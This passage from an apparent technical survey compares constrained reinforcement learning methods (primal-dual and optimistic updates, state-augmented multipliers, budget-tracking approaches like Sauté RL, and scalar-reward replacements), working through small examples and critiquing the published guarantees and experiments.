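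With step sizes of 0.6, the standard primal-dual method failed to converge on this example, while an optimistic method converged. The step size partly explains the failure. The KL penalty damps oscillations, and when the policy and multiplier update simultaneously, the standard iterates spiral inward near the solution if the multiplier's step size is below τ/(0.3 · 0.7), or about 0.24.

Li and colleagues prove that the last iterate of their method approaches the solution at a geometric rate when the distribution over responses is unrestricted. For neural networks, they prove convergence only to a neighborhood of the solution. The size of this neighborhood depends on the error in each update and on the smallest probability that the model gives to any response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ responses of 100 tokens, so the smallest probability is at most about 10⁻⁴⁵⁰,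 and the theorem is little help in judging how close a real language model gets.

They also trained a model with 7 billion parameters, choosing large step sizes to make the standard method unstable. The optimistic method ended with a policy that satisfied the safety constraint and kept a competitive reward, while the standard method became less safe. Learned reward and cost models, not people, scored the responses. Unlike the theory, the implementation makes only the multiplier update optimistic. Moskovitz and colleagues proved that this is not enough in general, although the KL penalty may provide the missing damping here.

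Some guarantees for language models still apply to a mixture of policies. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The method first trains one model on helpfulness preferences, then uses it to train a second model on safety preferences, adjusting the multiplier after each round. The bound on the violation after K rounds contains a term of order 1/√K and terms for estimation error, and it holds for a policy drawn uniformly from all K rounds. The analysis treats every prompt-response pair separately, and the paper leaves parameterized policies to future work.

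The experiments test two versions, neither of which draws from a mixture. One keeps the multiplier fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The other starts from the model trained with a multiplier of 2 and adjusts the multiplier using a learned cost model. Both compared well with most existing methods on helpfulness and safety scores, but the violation bound doesn't apply to either.

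## What is gained by making the multipliers part of the state?

An agent can satisfy its constraints in the long run without having an optimal policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train one policy that takes the multipliers as an extra input. They keep updating the multipliers after training, so the agent changes its behavior whenever it falls short on a constraint. They call the method state augmented constrained reinforcement learning (A-CRL) and motivate it with their monitoring problem.

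### The monitoring problem

In the earlier example, the agent moves between a hub R₀ and two regions, R₁ and R₂. It must spend at least 1/3 of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible in the hub. Returns are long-run averages, so V₀, V₁ and V₂ are the shares of time spent in the three states. The constraints leave at most 1/3 for the hub, and choosing each allowed action with probability 1/2 achieves this, so P* = 1/3.

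The combined reward is 1 in the hub, λ₁ in R₁ and λ₂ in R₂. The agent can spend at most half its time in the hub, because every visit there is followed by a visit to a region. The best long-run behavior for each pair of multipliers is then:

| Multipliers | Behavior that maximizes the Lagrangian |
|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Half the time in the hub, the other half in the region with the larger multiplier (either region if they are equal) |
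| λ₁ > 1 and λ₁ > λ₂ | Always in R₁ |
| λ₂ > 1 and λ₂ > λ₁ | Always in R₂ |
| λ₁ = λ₂ > 1 | Any division of time between R₁ and R₂, none in the hub |
| One equal to 1, the other smaller | Any division between the hub and the region with multiplier 1 |
| λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 | Anything |

Only the last row includes the optimal policy. That policy spends 1/3 of the time in each state, so the agent could shift a little time from any state to any other. If one state had a higher combined reward than another, such a shift would raise the Lagrangian. The optimal policy therefore maximizes the Lagrangian only if all three states have the same combined reward, in which case every other policy does too. The duality gap is zero, since d(1, 1) = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, but knowing λ* = (1, 1) doesn't help the agent choose a policy.

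### How A-CRL works

During training, A-CRL samples multipliers along with states and uses any standard reinforcement learning algorithm to maximize the reward r₀ + Σᵢ λᵢ(rᵢ − cᵢ). If training succeeds, the policy π(a | s, λ) maximizes the Lagrangian at every λ in the sampled range. The multipliers don't change during a training episode, so the agent doesn't learn to anticipate their updates. The thresholds cᵢ only add a constant to the reward, so a designer can change them later without retraining.

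During execution, the multipliers start at zero and time is divided into epochs of T₀ steps. In epoch k, the agent follows π(a | s, λₖ) and measures the average slack of each constraint. It then uses these averages in the usual dual descent update. Because the agent has already learned the policy for the new multipliers, it doesn't need to solve another MDP.

If a multiplier starts at zero and the update never has to stop it from becoming negative, then after k epochs

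λᵢ,ₖ = (η/T₀) Σₜ (cᵢ − rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)),

where the sum runs over all steps so far. The multiplier is therefore proportional to the accumulated deficit and serves as the agent's memory of it. Keeping the multiplier at or above zero limits how much credit the agent gets for past surpluses. Otherwise an agent that had exceeded a threshold for a year could ignore it for a long time afterwards.

The optimal stationary policy for the monitoring problem uses randomness and no memory, while A-CRL can do without the randomness because it has memory. Take η = 0.5 and T₀ = 10, and suppose that the agent divides its visits evenly between the regions when both multipliers are equal and at most 1. If we ignore the steps it spends traveling when it switches, the run settles into a cycle of six epochs:

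| Epochs | λ₁ | λ₂ | Behavior | Shares of time in R₀, R₁, R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.042 | 1.042 | Stay in R₁ | 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0.708 | 1.208 | Stay in R₂ | 0, 0, 1 |
| 3 to 6 | 0.875 to 1 | 0.875 to 1 | Keep returning to the hub | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Average | | | | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

None of the three behaviors satisfies both constraints, but their average over the cycle is optimal.

### What the theorem guarantees

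The main theorem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues assumes that the agent follows an exact Lagrangian maximizer in each epoch, and that:

- Slater's condition holds;
- |rᵢ(s, a) − cᵢ| is at most B for every state, action and constraint;
- the average of rᵢ over an epoch is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average Vᵢ.

With probability one, the long-run average of each rᵢ is then at least cᵢ. The expected long-run average of r₀ is at least P* − ηB²/2, by the earlier argument for averages over iterates, with the same caveat for several constraints. In the monitoring problem B = 2/3, so for η = 0.5 the published bound allows a loss of 1/9, a third of P*, but the cycle in the table has no loss.

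The first part of the guarantee is stronger than a mixture policy's, because each robot that runs A-CRL satisfies the constraint over its own lifetime, if that lifetime is long enough. The robot also stores only one network.

The theorem doesn't show that the policy converges. If the multiplier updates stop, the agent keeps following its policy from that epoch, which could mean staying in R₁ forever.

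The third assumption is also hard to satisfy exactly. If the agent is in R₂ when it switches to R₁, it needs two steps to reach R₁, so it spends only 8 of that epoch's 10 steps there and the measured average is 0.8 instead of 1. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a second version for epochs long enough to make this bias small. This version keeps the feasibility guarantee and subtracts a further error term β from the reward bound, but it requires the dual function to rise fast enough away from its minimum.

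The same argument still works when training is imperfect. If the learned policy is within δ of maximizing the Lagrangian at every multiplier that occurs in execution, the reward bound is lower by δ. A network that changes its behavior gradually around λ = (1, 1) instead of jumping therefore lowers the bound only slightly, because all policies have nearly the same Lagrangian there.

### Violations along the way

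A multiplier can rise only if the agent violates the corresponding constraint. For the multiplier to get from zero to λᵢ*, the accumulated deficit must be at least λᵢ*T₀/η. In the monitoring problem with η = 0.5 and T₀ = 10, this means the agent must spend at least 20 fewer steps in each region than required. While the agent keeps returning to the hub, each epoch adds only 1/24 to the multipliers, so the agent behaves the same way for the first 25 epochs and spends only 1/4 of its time in each region. Any mission shorter than 250 steps would end with both constraints violated.

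This makes A-CRL a method for continuing tasks. Resetting the multipliers to zero before each short mission means the agent never makes up its deficits. Carrying the multipliers over from one mission to the next fixes the average across missions, but not the violations within them. A smaller η improves the reward bound but increases the deficit that the agent must first accumulate. Starting from a good estimate of λ* avoids much of this initial deficit.

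The agent also has to observe the constraint rewards after deployment to update the multipliers. In return, a designer can use the multipliers to bound the violation. As shown earlier, if multiplier i started at zero and equals λᵢ(K) after K epochs, the average shortfall is at most λᵢ(K)/(ηK), regardless of how well training went.

### The original experiments

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran A-CRL on the monitoring problem for 1,000 epochs with η = 0.5 and T₀ = 10. In epoch 989, λ₁ rose above 1 and the agent's probability of staying in R₁ went from 0 to 1. The share of time in R₁ was not 1/3 in any of the last 20 epochs, but it averaged 1/3 over the whole run.

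They compare against the primal-dual run described earlier, in which the policy took about 8,000 rollouts to switch after λ₁ passed 1. This delay is a real disadvantage of learning online, but the comparison overstates it somewhat because the primal-dual run used a multiplier step size η of 0.0025. The deficit that produces a given multiplier is proportional to 1/η, so even without any delay, the same value of λ₁ corresponds to a deficit 200 times as large as in the A-CRL run.

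In the larger test, the agent moves around a 10-by-10 square and must spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, respectively. After a million training iterations, the agent moved toward whichever region had the largest multiplier. With η = 0.01 and the multipliers updated after every step, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

This is good evidence for feasibility but doesn't test near-optimality, because the main reward is zero everywhere. The requirements also add up to only half of the agent's time. Since satisfying them doesn't reduce the main reward, the optimal multipliers are zero, which makes the combined reward zero everywhere. Only the deficits that build up during the run guide the agent. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this experiment either, because the agent's position at a single step isn't an unbiased estimate of where it spends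 its time.

### Learning a whole range of multipliers

A-CRL has to learn many policies instead of one. *Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression* (2025) writes the training objective as an expected Lagrangian over a joint distribution of multipliers and network configurations. A single network maximizes this average, so if training rarely samples the few multipliers that matter, the network may perform poorly at them. *QoS-aware State-Augmented Learnable Algorithm for Wireless Coexistence Parameter Management* (2025) also puts the multipliers in the state, and presents a single adaptive policy as a way to avoid optimizing over many parameter sets.

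Ko, Jeong and Hong (2026), in *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications*, measured how much a badly chosen range worsens performance. They simulated a mobile network of seven cells and 100 users. One application switches cells off to save energy, and another balances the load. The constraint limits the share of users who have no coverage or get less than 80% of the data rate they need. Policies trained separately for three different limits saved 21.1%, 25.4% and 32.0% of the energy.

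When Ko and colleagues sampled multipliers between 0.4 and 15, the savings were similar, but two of the three service levels could not be reached in most of the five training runs. Sampling between 0.1 and 50 reached nearly all the levels but saved 6.8 to 9.2 percentage points less energy. Only 28% of these samples led to service levels in the useful range. Part of the drop in savings may come from the load-balancing application, which is trained at the same time and is also trained on more irrelevant situations.

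The ATTUNE method samples the service level instead and looks up the multiplier in a table, which it corrects during training using the measured service. A single ATTUNE policy reached all three levels in every run, and its savings differed from the specialized policies' savings by at most 0.32 percentage points, with confidence intervals that included zero. So learning a range can cause little loss in performance, but only if one knows roughly which multipliers the agent will need.

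After deployment, ATTUNE multiplies λ by a factor that depends on the relative violation, so the logarithm of λ records the deficit. The initial adjustment took 2 to 9 cycles, each a compressed day of traffic. If the largest allowed multiplier can't bring the service to the required level, λ stays at its cap and the violation continues.

Ko and colleagues assume in part of their analysis that the service level changes smoothly with λ. Some fixed multiplier would then meet the target without switching between policies. Their results are therefore of little use for understanding ties, but they show a different benefit of updating the multiplier. The right value depends on the traffic and on the other application, both of which can change after training. In 20 tests that paired the energy-saving application with a load balancer from a different training run, the service level stayed within 0.005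 of the target without retraining.

### Many agents with a shared constraint

*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) extends A-CRL to many agents that share a resource but don't otherwise affect one another. In the paper's example, each building decides how much of its electricity to take from the grid and how much from its battery. Average grid use over all buildings must stay below 27% of peak demand, and each building must eventually meet its own demand.

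Each building keeps its own copy of the multiplier for the grid limit. It updates the copy by comparing its own use with an equal share of the limit, then moves it toward the average of its neighbors' copies. Without this second step, the buildings with twice the normal demand could not keep to an equal share. Their multipliers rose to the cap of 15, and unmet demand kept growing. With it, the copies converged and the group met both requirements, at a cost within 0.2% of a central controller's. The method worked with up to 1,000 agents.

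Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also trained 414 policies with different fixed multipliers. Only 7 stayed within the grid limit without postponing more and more demand, which shows how hard it would be to pick fixed multipliers by hand. The count doesn't show how often ties caused the failures, because many may be due to wrong multipliers.

Their bound on the constraint violation assumes that each agent's grid use changes at a limited rate as λ changes. They argue that neural networks satisfy this naturally because λ is a continuous input. But in a problem like the monitoring example, a well-trained network has to change its behavior almost abruptly at λ = (1, 1), which makes the bound very weak.

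### Planning with the accumulated violation

A-CRL's theorem describes what happens in the limit. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, obtain a guarantee for a finite number of steps T by putting the accumulated violation z itself into the state. With a threshold of 0, z starts at zero and decreases by r₁ at each step. The agent's reward is

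r₀ + Φ(zₜ) − Φ(zₜ₊₁),

where Φ is zero for negative z, grows quadratically up to z = W, and then grows linearly with slope Λ. When we add up the rewards, all the intermediate values of Φ cancel, which leaves the total main reward minus Φ at the final z.

The slope of Φ acts as a multiplier. For z between 0 and W, the slope is Λz/W, so it is proportional to the accumulated violation, as in A-CRL. Here Λ/W plays the role of the step size. Unlike in A-CRL, the agent plans for how its actions will change z. The linear part of Φ keeps the slope bounded, and hence also the reward at each step.

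The reward function on the enlarged state also stays fixed during learning. In a primal-dual method, each multiplier update changes the reward and therefore the value of every state, which makes it harder to bound the errors from estimating the transition probabilities. The best earlier guarantee for an efficient algorithm in weakly communicating CMDPs was of order T^(2/3). Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total reward shortfall and the total violation are both at most of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Surpluses can still cancel violations in these totals.

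Their algorithm needs a finite set of states and actions, a known amount of slack, and bounds on how much the optimal policy's values differ between states. It also plans for every possible value of z, so its computation grows like T^2.5. A run ten times as long takes about 300 times as much computation. In simulations of 32,000 steps, both totals grew more slowly than T and were lower than those of an earlier primal-dual method.

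## What is gained by making the remaining budget part of the state?

An agent that can see how much of its budget is left can satisfy a constraint in every episode instead of only on average. It needs no multipliers, and it doesn't have to choose the right policy from a set of tied ones. But it solves a stricter problem than the CMDP, so the optimal reward is often lower and sometimes there is no solution.

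### Why the current state is not enough

In an ordinary MDP, the best action in a state depends only on what can happen from there on. The two-state example shows that this fails in a CMDP. When the agent starts in L with probability β > 1/2, the best p is (2β − 1)/β, according to *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, which gives a return of 2(1 − β). What can happen from L onward is the same for every β, but the best p depends on how often the agent starts in R, because those starts produce the surplus that offsets going right.

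No single stationary policy is therefore optimal for every start distribution. The policy p = 2/3, which is optimal for β = 0.75, wastes reward for smaller β and violates the constraint for larger β:

| β | Best p | Optimal V₀ | V₀ at p = 2/3 | V₁ at p = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 8/9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

For any fixed β, a stationary policy is enough, but an agent meant to do well for every β needs information that the state doesn't contain.

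McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, notes that an expected cost depends on every course an episode might take, not just the one it has taken. The cost so far is therefore the wrong information to track when the constraint is on an expected cost. McMahan instead gives the agent an artificial budget for its expected future cost. Whenever the agent acts, it also chooses a budget for each possible next state, and the current cost plus the average of these budgets must not exceed its present budget.

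In the two-state example, the agent gains 1 whenever it starts in R, so its budget allows an expected loss of (1 − β)/β when it starts in L. The agent is optimal for every β if it goes right with probability (1 − β)/β, or always if that number exceeds 1. The budget contains what the agent needs to know about β. However, choosing a budget for every next state takes a lot of computation, and McMahan shows that even a single Bellman update becomes NP-hard.

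### Tracking what is left

The bookkeeping is simpler if every episode has to satisfy the constraint by itself. Suppose each step has a safety cost ℓ(s, a) ≥ 0, and the discounted costs of an episode may add up to at most b. The agent then tracks a budget variable z, which starts at b and changes according to

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − ℓ(sₜ, aₜ))/γ.

Dividing by γ accounts for discounting. A cost counts for less if it comes a step later, so the remaining budget can cover a larger cost at the next step. For example, if an agent incurs a cost of (1 − γ)b at every step, z stays at b and the discounted costs add up to b. Without discounting, z is the budget minus the costs so far.

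Since costs are never negative, z stays below zero once it falls there. An episode therefore satisfies the constraint exactly when z never becomes negative. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) builds this condition into the objective. The agent minimizes a task cost, which is replaced by a large constant n at every step where z is below zero. For an agent that maximizes reward, the equivalent is a very negative reward at every step after the budget is exceeded.

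Their theorem assumes bounded, nonnegative costs, a compact set of actions and transitions that vary continuously. Under these assumptions, the reshaped problem satisfies a Bellman equation for every finite n, and an optimal policy needs only s and z as inputs. As n grows, the optimal values rise toward those of the problem with an infinite penalty.

With an infinite penalty, any policy that has a positive probability of exceeding its budget has an infinite expected cost. So if the optimal expected cost is finite, every optimal policy satisfies the constraint almost surely (with probability 1) and has the lowest expected task cost among policies that do, which makes ties harmless. But this constraint applies to every trajectory, whereas the CMDP limits only the average over trajectories.

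### The two-state example, with and without credit

If each episode must satisfy r₁ ≥ 0 by itself, the agent has to go left whenever it starts in L. It earns 1 from R and nothing from L, so V₀ = 0.25, half the CMDP's optimum.

Now suppose that the agent can carry credit from one episode to the next. Its credit z starts at zero, each start in R adds 1, and going right costs 1. In L, the agent goes right if z is at least 1 and left otherwise. Four episodes might look like this:

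| Start | Credit before | Action | r₀ | Credit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | LEFT | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0 | STAY | 1 | 1 |
| L | 1 | RIGHT | 1 | 0 |
| L | 0 | LEFT | 0 | 0 |

This deterministic rule never overdraws the budget, and in the long run it earns the CMDP's optimum of 0.5 per episode. Each start in R earns 1 and allows one later move to the right, which earns another 1. The total reward is therefore twice the number of starts in R, minus the agent's unused credit. Since a quarter of the episodes start in R, the expected total after K episodes is 0.5K minus the expected unused credit, which is never more than 0.5. In the long run, the agent has no credit two-thirds of the time, so it goes left in two-thirds of its starts in L, as often as the policy p = 2/3 does.

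The rule doesn't use β. Its long-run average is 0.8 for β = 0.6 and 0.2 for β = 0.9, which is optimal in both cases. It also never runs a deficit, while A-CRL has to build one up before its multipliers rise.

The theory of Sauté RL allows only nonnegative costs, so it doesn't cover this version. With credit, an agent could temporarily exceed its budget and still finish with some left. McMahan distinguishes almost-sure constraints on the final total from anytime constraints, which must hold after every step. The credit rule satisfies the stricter, anytime constraint.

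### How Sauté RL performed

Sauté RL changes the environment rather than the learning algorithm, so Sootla and colleagues could combine it with five standard algorithms, two of which learn a model of the environment. They compared it with Lagrangian methods and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which enforces the constraint in each policy update. Most tests used five training runs with 100 episodes each.

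In a task where the agent had to swing up a pendulum while avoiding certain angles, the three model-free versions of Sauté RL stayed within the budget in every test episode. The Lagrangian methods and CPO exceeded it in some episodes. Sootla and colleagues describe their policies as safe with probability 1, but 500 episodes are too few to establish that. Even if the episodes were independent, a true violation rate of up to 0.6% would be compatible with the result at 95% confidence. They themselves say that landing a plane safely with probability 0.99 may not be enough.

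A navigation task from Safety Gym shows the difference between the two kinds of constraint more clearly. A simulated robot had to reach a goal near an unsafe region, with a cost budget of 20. These figures come from training:

| Method | Mean reward | Mean cost | 90th percentile of cost | 99th percentile of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 2.89 | 16.18 | 52 | 55.08 |
| Lagrangian | 2.96 | 19.21 | 52 | 55.05 |
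| CPO | 2.93 | 17.92 | 52 | 58.04 |
| Sauté RL | 2.77 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

The Lagrangian method kept its average cost within the budget of 20, although at least a tenth of its episodes cost 52 or more. Those episodes don't mean it failed to solve the CMDP, which constrains only the average cost. The unconstrained agent's average cost was also below 20, so it already satisfied that constraint.

Sauté RL used only about 1% of its budget on average and lost little reward. At least 99% of its episodes had zero cost, so the rest must have had an average cost of about 19 or more, which is close to the limit. In separate tests, a few episodes exceeded the limit.

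On a double pendulum, the Lagrangian method and CPO learned to favor the task from some start positions and safety from others, much as starts in R offset moves to the right in the two-state example. When Sootla and colleagues hid z from the agent in the same environment but kept the penalty, the agent left much of its budget unused and performed worse on the task. Hiding z made little difference in the swing-up task, where all episodes started in nearly the same position and so had similar budgets left at any given time.

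Because the budget is the starting value of z, one policy can also work for many budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained a policy on budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, then tested it at 40 and 80. It satisfied the constraint more reliably than policies trained only on a budget of 60.

### Is a large finite penalty safe?

The convergence theorem shows that the values converge, but as with the dual problem, nearly correct values don't guarantee a good policy. When n is finite, so is the penalty for a violation, and the agent will risk one if the probability is small enough. With γ = 0.99 and n = 200, the penalty for overdrawing immediately is at most 200/0.01 = 20,000. If a shortcut saves a task cost of 1 and has a one-in-a-million chance of overdrawing, the expected penalty is at most 0.02, so the agent takes the shortcut.

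Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, bound this risk for a similar method. Their state contains the cost so far. If an episode's total cost D exceeds the limit b, they subtract wD from its reward, where w is a penalty weight. Let V_free be the best return without a constraint and V_safe the best return of a policy that never exceeds the limit. The safe policy pays no penalty, so an optimal policy for the penalized problem must do at least as well:

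V_free − w E[D; D > b] ≥ V_safe,

where the expectation counts only the episodes that exceed the limit. Their cost is more than b, and therefore

Pr(D > b) ≤ (V_free − V_safe)/(wb).

With V_free = 100, V_safe = 60 and b = 10, a weight of 400 keeps the violation probability at or below 1%. Guaranteeing a probability of at most one in a million by this bound requires a weight of 4 million.

Such large penalties can make training harder. In Sootla and colleagues' double-pendulum task, with a budget of 40, the average reward rose from 75 at n = 0, where the agent stops earning reward once it exceeds the budget, to 84 at n = 1,000, then fell to 76 at n = 100,000. At least 95% of episodes stayed within the budget in every case, but unusually costly episodes became more common again at n = 10,000 and above. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, since the ordinary task costs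 are between 0 and 1. A moderate n therefore worked better in this experiment, although the theory calls for the largest possible n.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that a large enough finite w makes the policy feasible for the ordinary constraint on expected cost. This doesn't solve the recovery problem, because the policy may be far from optimal. To apply the result to the two-state example, we can make the costs nonnegative by setting them to 1 for LEFT, 2 for RIGHT and 0 for STAY, with a limit of 1. Going right then earns 1 − 2w, so the agent always goes right if w < 1/2 and always goes left if w > 1/2. The theorem requires w ≥ 3, which gives a feasible policy that earns 0.25 instead of 0.5. As with the multiplier, only a tie at w = 1/2 allows the optimal policy.

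To keep the policy from being too cautious, one of their algorithms lowers w by 5% whenever every recent episode was within the limit, until w reaches a fixed minimum. This can recover some reward, but w may fall below the value that the theorem requires.

### A bounded penalty for continuing tasks

An infinite penalty is unsuitable for an agent that has to learn during a single long run. The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities at first, so it can't rule out exceeding the budget, and infinite penalties would hide any difference between its available actions. The average-reward method that Yu and colleagues published in September 2026 therefore uses a bounded penalty. With its potential Φ, an extra unit of accumulated violation z adds a penalty of about Λz/W until z reaches W, and Λ after that, while reducing z lowers the total penalty.

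Let S and A be the numbers of states and actions, and let C be the slack in Slater's condition. Let h₀ and h₁ measure how much the optimal policy's long-run totals of r₀ and r₁ depend on the start state, and let h_λ be the same measure for the combined reward at λ*. With high probability, and up to constants and logarithmic factors, the totals after T steps satisfy

reward shortfall ≤ (h₀ + (1 + h₁ + h₁²)/C) S²A√T, and

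violation ≤ (h₀ + h₁ + h₁²) S²A√T + h_λ√T.

For 10 states and 4 actions, S²A is 400. Even if all the other factors were 1, the bound on the average violation would drop below 1 only after 160,000 steps.

The algorithm uses no multipliers, but strong duality is essential to the proof. Yu and colleagues first show that the reward shortfall plus Φ(z) at the end of the run is at most of order √T. This bound alone would allow a large z if the agent gained enough reward by violating the constraint. Strong duality limits this gain to about λ* per unit of violation, while the penalty for large z is Λ per unit. With Λ = 2/C and λ* ≤ 1/C, each unit of violation beyond W adds at least 1/C more penalty than reward. Since W = √T, the total violation is at most of order √T.

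Unlike Sauté RL, this method lets the agent overdraw the budget by design. In the two-state example, C = 0.25 gives Λ = 8. If we treat the episodes as one long run of T = 10,000 steps, then W = 100. Going right gains 1 in reward and incurs a penalty of about 8z/100, so an agent that knows the transitions overdraws until z is about 12.5. This overdraft averages only 0.00125 per episode, which may be acceptable for an energy budget but not for collisions.

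In the simulations, two of the earlier methods had violations that grew in proportion to T. The new method's totals grew more slowly for every exploration bonus up to the standard size, whereas each earlier method had a total that grew in proportion to T at some setting. The theorem assumes that an optimal stationary policy exists, so it doesn't cover the stay-or-switch example.

### What the stricter constraint costs

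Tracking z makes the state space larger. The grid that Yu and colleagues use has about 4T^1.5 values of z, or 4 million for T = 10,000. Learning the transitions doesn't take more data, though, because z changes by a known rule when the costs are known. But in the setting Sootla and colleagues study, a network has to learn how to act at each z, and they expect that a Lagrangian method can be more sample-efficient.

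The stricter constraint also makes the problem harder to solve. According to McMahan, finding an optimal randomized policy takes polynomial time for constraints on expected cost, but it is NP-hard for almost-sure, anytime and chance constraints. (A chance constraint limits the probability of exceeding the budget.) In the knapsack problem, for example, an agent takes or leaves items one at a time, and the total weight it takes must not exceed a capacity. If the constraint applies only to the expected weight, the agent can take an item with probability 1/2 and count half its weight. An almost-sure constraint rules this out, so the agent has to find the best combination of whole items.

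McMahan gives a polynomial-time algorithm for all these constraint types that achieves at least the optimal reward but may exceed the budget by up to ε. With H steps per episode and S states, each additional constraint multiplies the algorithm's running-time bound by at least H⁶S⁴/ε³ if costs vary by at least 1. For ten steps and ten states, that is a factor of 10¹⁰ even when ε = 1. If the number of constraints grows with the size of the problem, even finding a policy that exceeds the budgets by at most ε can be NP-hard. Sauté RL's theory and experiments cover only one constraint.

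One could try to remove the excess by first lowering the budget by ε. Under a constraint on expected cost, this lowers the optimal value only slightly because the perturbation function is concave, but under an almost-sure constraint the optimal value can jump. If the only item in a knapsack problem weighs exactly as much as the capacity, any reduction in capacity lowers the optimal value to zero.

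An almost-sure constraint may also be impossible to satisfy. Sootla and colleagues mention Gaussian transitions as a case that meets their continuity assumption. But Gaussian noise can push a robot into an unsafe region from anywhere, and if the robot stays there long enough, it will exceed any budget. Every policy may then have an infinite expected cost, so the infinite-penalty problem no longer distinguishes between them. In their Safety Gym tests, Sootla and colleagues fixed the position of the unsafe region instead of placing it at random, to avoid problems with no solution.

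Finally, the agent has to keep measuring its costs after deployment. If its sensors register only 90% of each cost, an agent that appears to spend exactly its budget spends 11% more. A stationary policy for the CMDP doesn't need these measurements once training is over. Sauté RL also doesn't prevent violations during training, when the agent still has to learn the penalty for exceeding its budget.

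## Can a single scalar reward replace a constraint?

A scalar reward that depends only on the original states and actions can't replace a constraint in general. Any such reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so it can't make a randomized policy the only optimal one, even when the constrained problem requires randomization. The most useful exception is a strict ban on certain states.

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of one scalar reward. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári reads it mainly as advice to work on single-objective problems first. A narrower reading is that one reward is enough for any problem we might want an agent to solve. We can test this narrower reading on a CMDP by asking whether some reward r(s, a) has exactly the same optimal policies as the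 CMDP.

### The general argument

In state L of the two-state example, the agent chooses between LEFT and RIGHT, and only the first action counts. Whatever rewards the two actions have, the expected reward is linear in p. It is therefore highest at p = 0, at p = 1 or, if the rewards are equal, at every p, so no reward makes p = 2/3 the only optimum.

The same reasoning applies to other finite CMDPs. As with the Lagrangian, the maximizers of the return under r form a face of the polytope of occupancy measures. Conversely, every face is the set of maximizers of some linear function, and every linear function of the occupancy measure is the return under some reward. So an exact replacement exists if and only if the CMDP's optimal occupancy measures form a face of the polytope. Usually they don't, because the constraint cuts through the interior of a face.

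This argument applies to every reward on the original states, not only weighted sums of r₀, …, rₘ. In the monitoring problem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, for example, no reward on the three states can single out the optimal policies. A deterministic policy always leaves the hub for the same region, so it can't keep visiting both regions.

A weaker requirement is that every policy optimal for the reward is also optimal in the CMDP, even if the reward does not make all of the CMDP's optimal policies optimal. Such a reward exists whenever the CMDP has a deterministic optimal policy, since one can use a reward that assigns 1 to that policy's action in each state and 0 to every other action. But constructing this reward requires already knowing an optimal policy.

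### The same Pareto front

In 2019, Paternain and colleagues wrote that the weights in a combined reward and the thresholds in a CMDP "trace the same Pareto front". With one constraint, the Pareto front consists of the pairs (V₁, V₀) in which neither return can increase unless the other decreases.

In the two-state example, the front is the straight line V₀ = 0.5 − V₁ between V₁ = −0.5 and V₁ = 0.25. Moving the threshold from one end to the other selects each point in turn. A weight below 1 selects the left end, a weight above 1 selects the right end, and a weight of 1 makes every point on the line optimal. So the claim is true of optimal values, since for every threshold some weight gives the correct dual value, but not of the policies that an algorithm returns. A finite CMDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so a solver that returns only these can reach only finitely many points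 on the front, however finely the designer varies the weight.

### A reward that keeps changing

In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) study a larger class of problems, in which the agent minimizes a convex function f of its occupancy measure ν. This class includes CMDPs, imitating an expert's occupancy measure, and exploring as evenly as possible. They prove that some of these problems have no fixed reward with the same optimal policies, again because a fixed reward always has a deterministic optimal policy.

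The remedy is a game between two players. A convex function is the maximum of its tangent planes, which gives

f(ν) = max over y of [ Σ y(s, a) ν(s, a) − f*(y) ],

where y assigns a cost to each state-action pair and f*(y) doesn't depend on the policy. The cost player chooses y. The policy player then faces an ordinary MDP with reward −y, which any standard algorithm can solve. After K rounds, the average of the occupancy measures is within ε + δ of the minimum of f, where ε and δ bound the two players' average regrets. A player's regret is the amount by which it did worse than its best fixed choice in hindsight. For suitable players, both bounds are of order 1/√K.

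Suppose an agent has one state and two actions and should use them equally often, so f is the negative entropy. The cost player can use the gradient of f at the average so far, which gives each action a reward of −ln(its share) − 1. If one action has a share of 80%, its reward is about −0.78 and the other's is about 0.61. The agent then switches to the less-used action, whose reward falls as its share grows. Each action's share approaches one half, and the agent never needs to randomize.

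In a CMDP, the cost player in effect chooses the multipliers. If it takes gradient steps and the policy player solves each MDP exactly, the game is the dual descent described earlier. Zahavy and colleagues note that other cost players are harder to use. For example, one that always picks the worst multipliers for the current policy would make them infinite whenever the policy violates a constraint. So reward is enough for a CMDP only if the reward can change, and the guarantee applies to the average of the policies, not to the last one.

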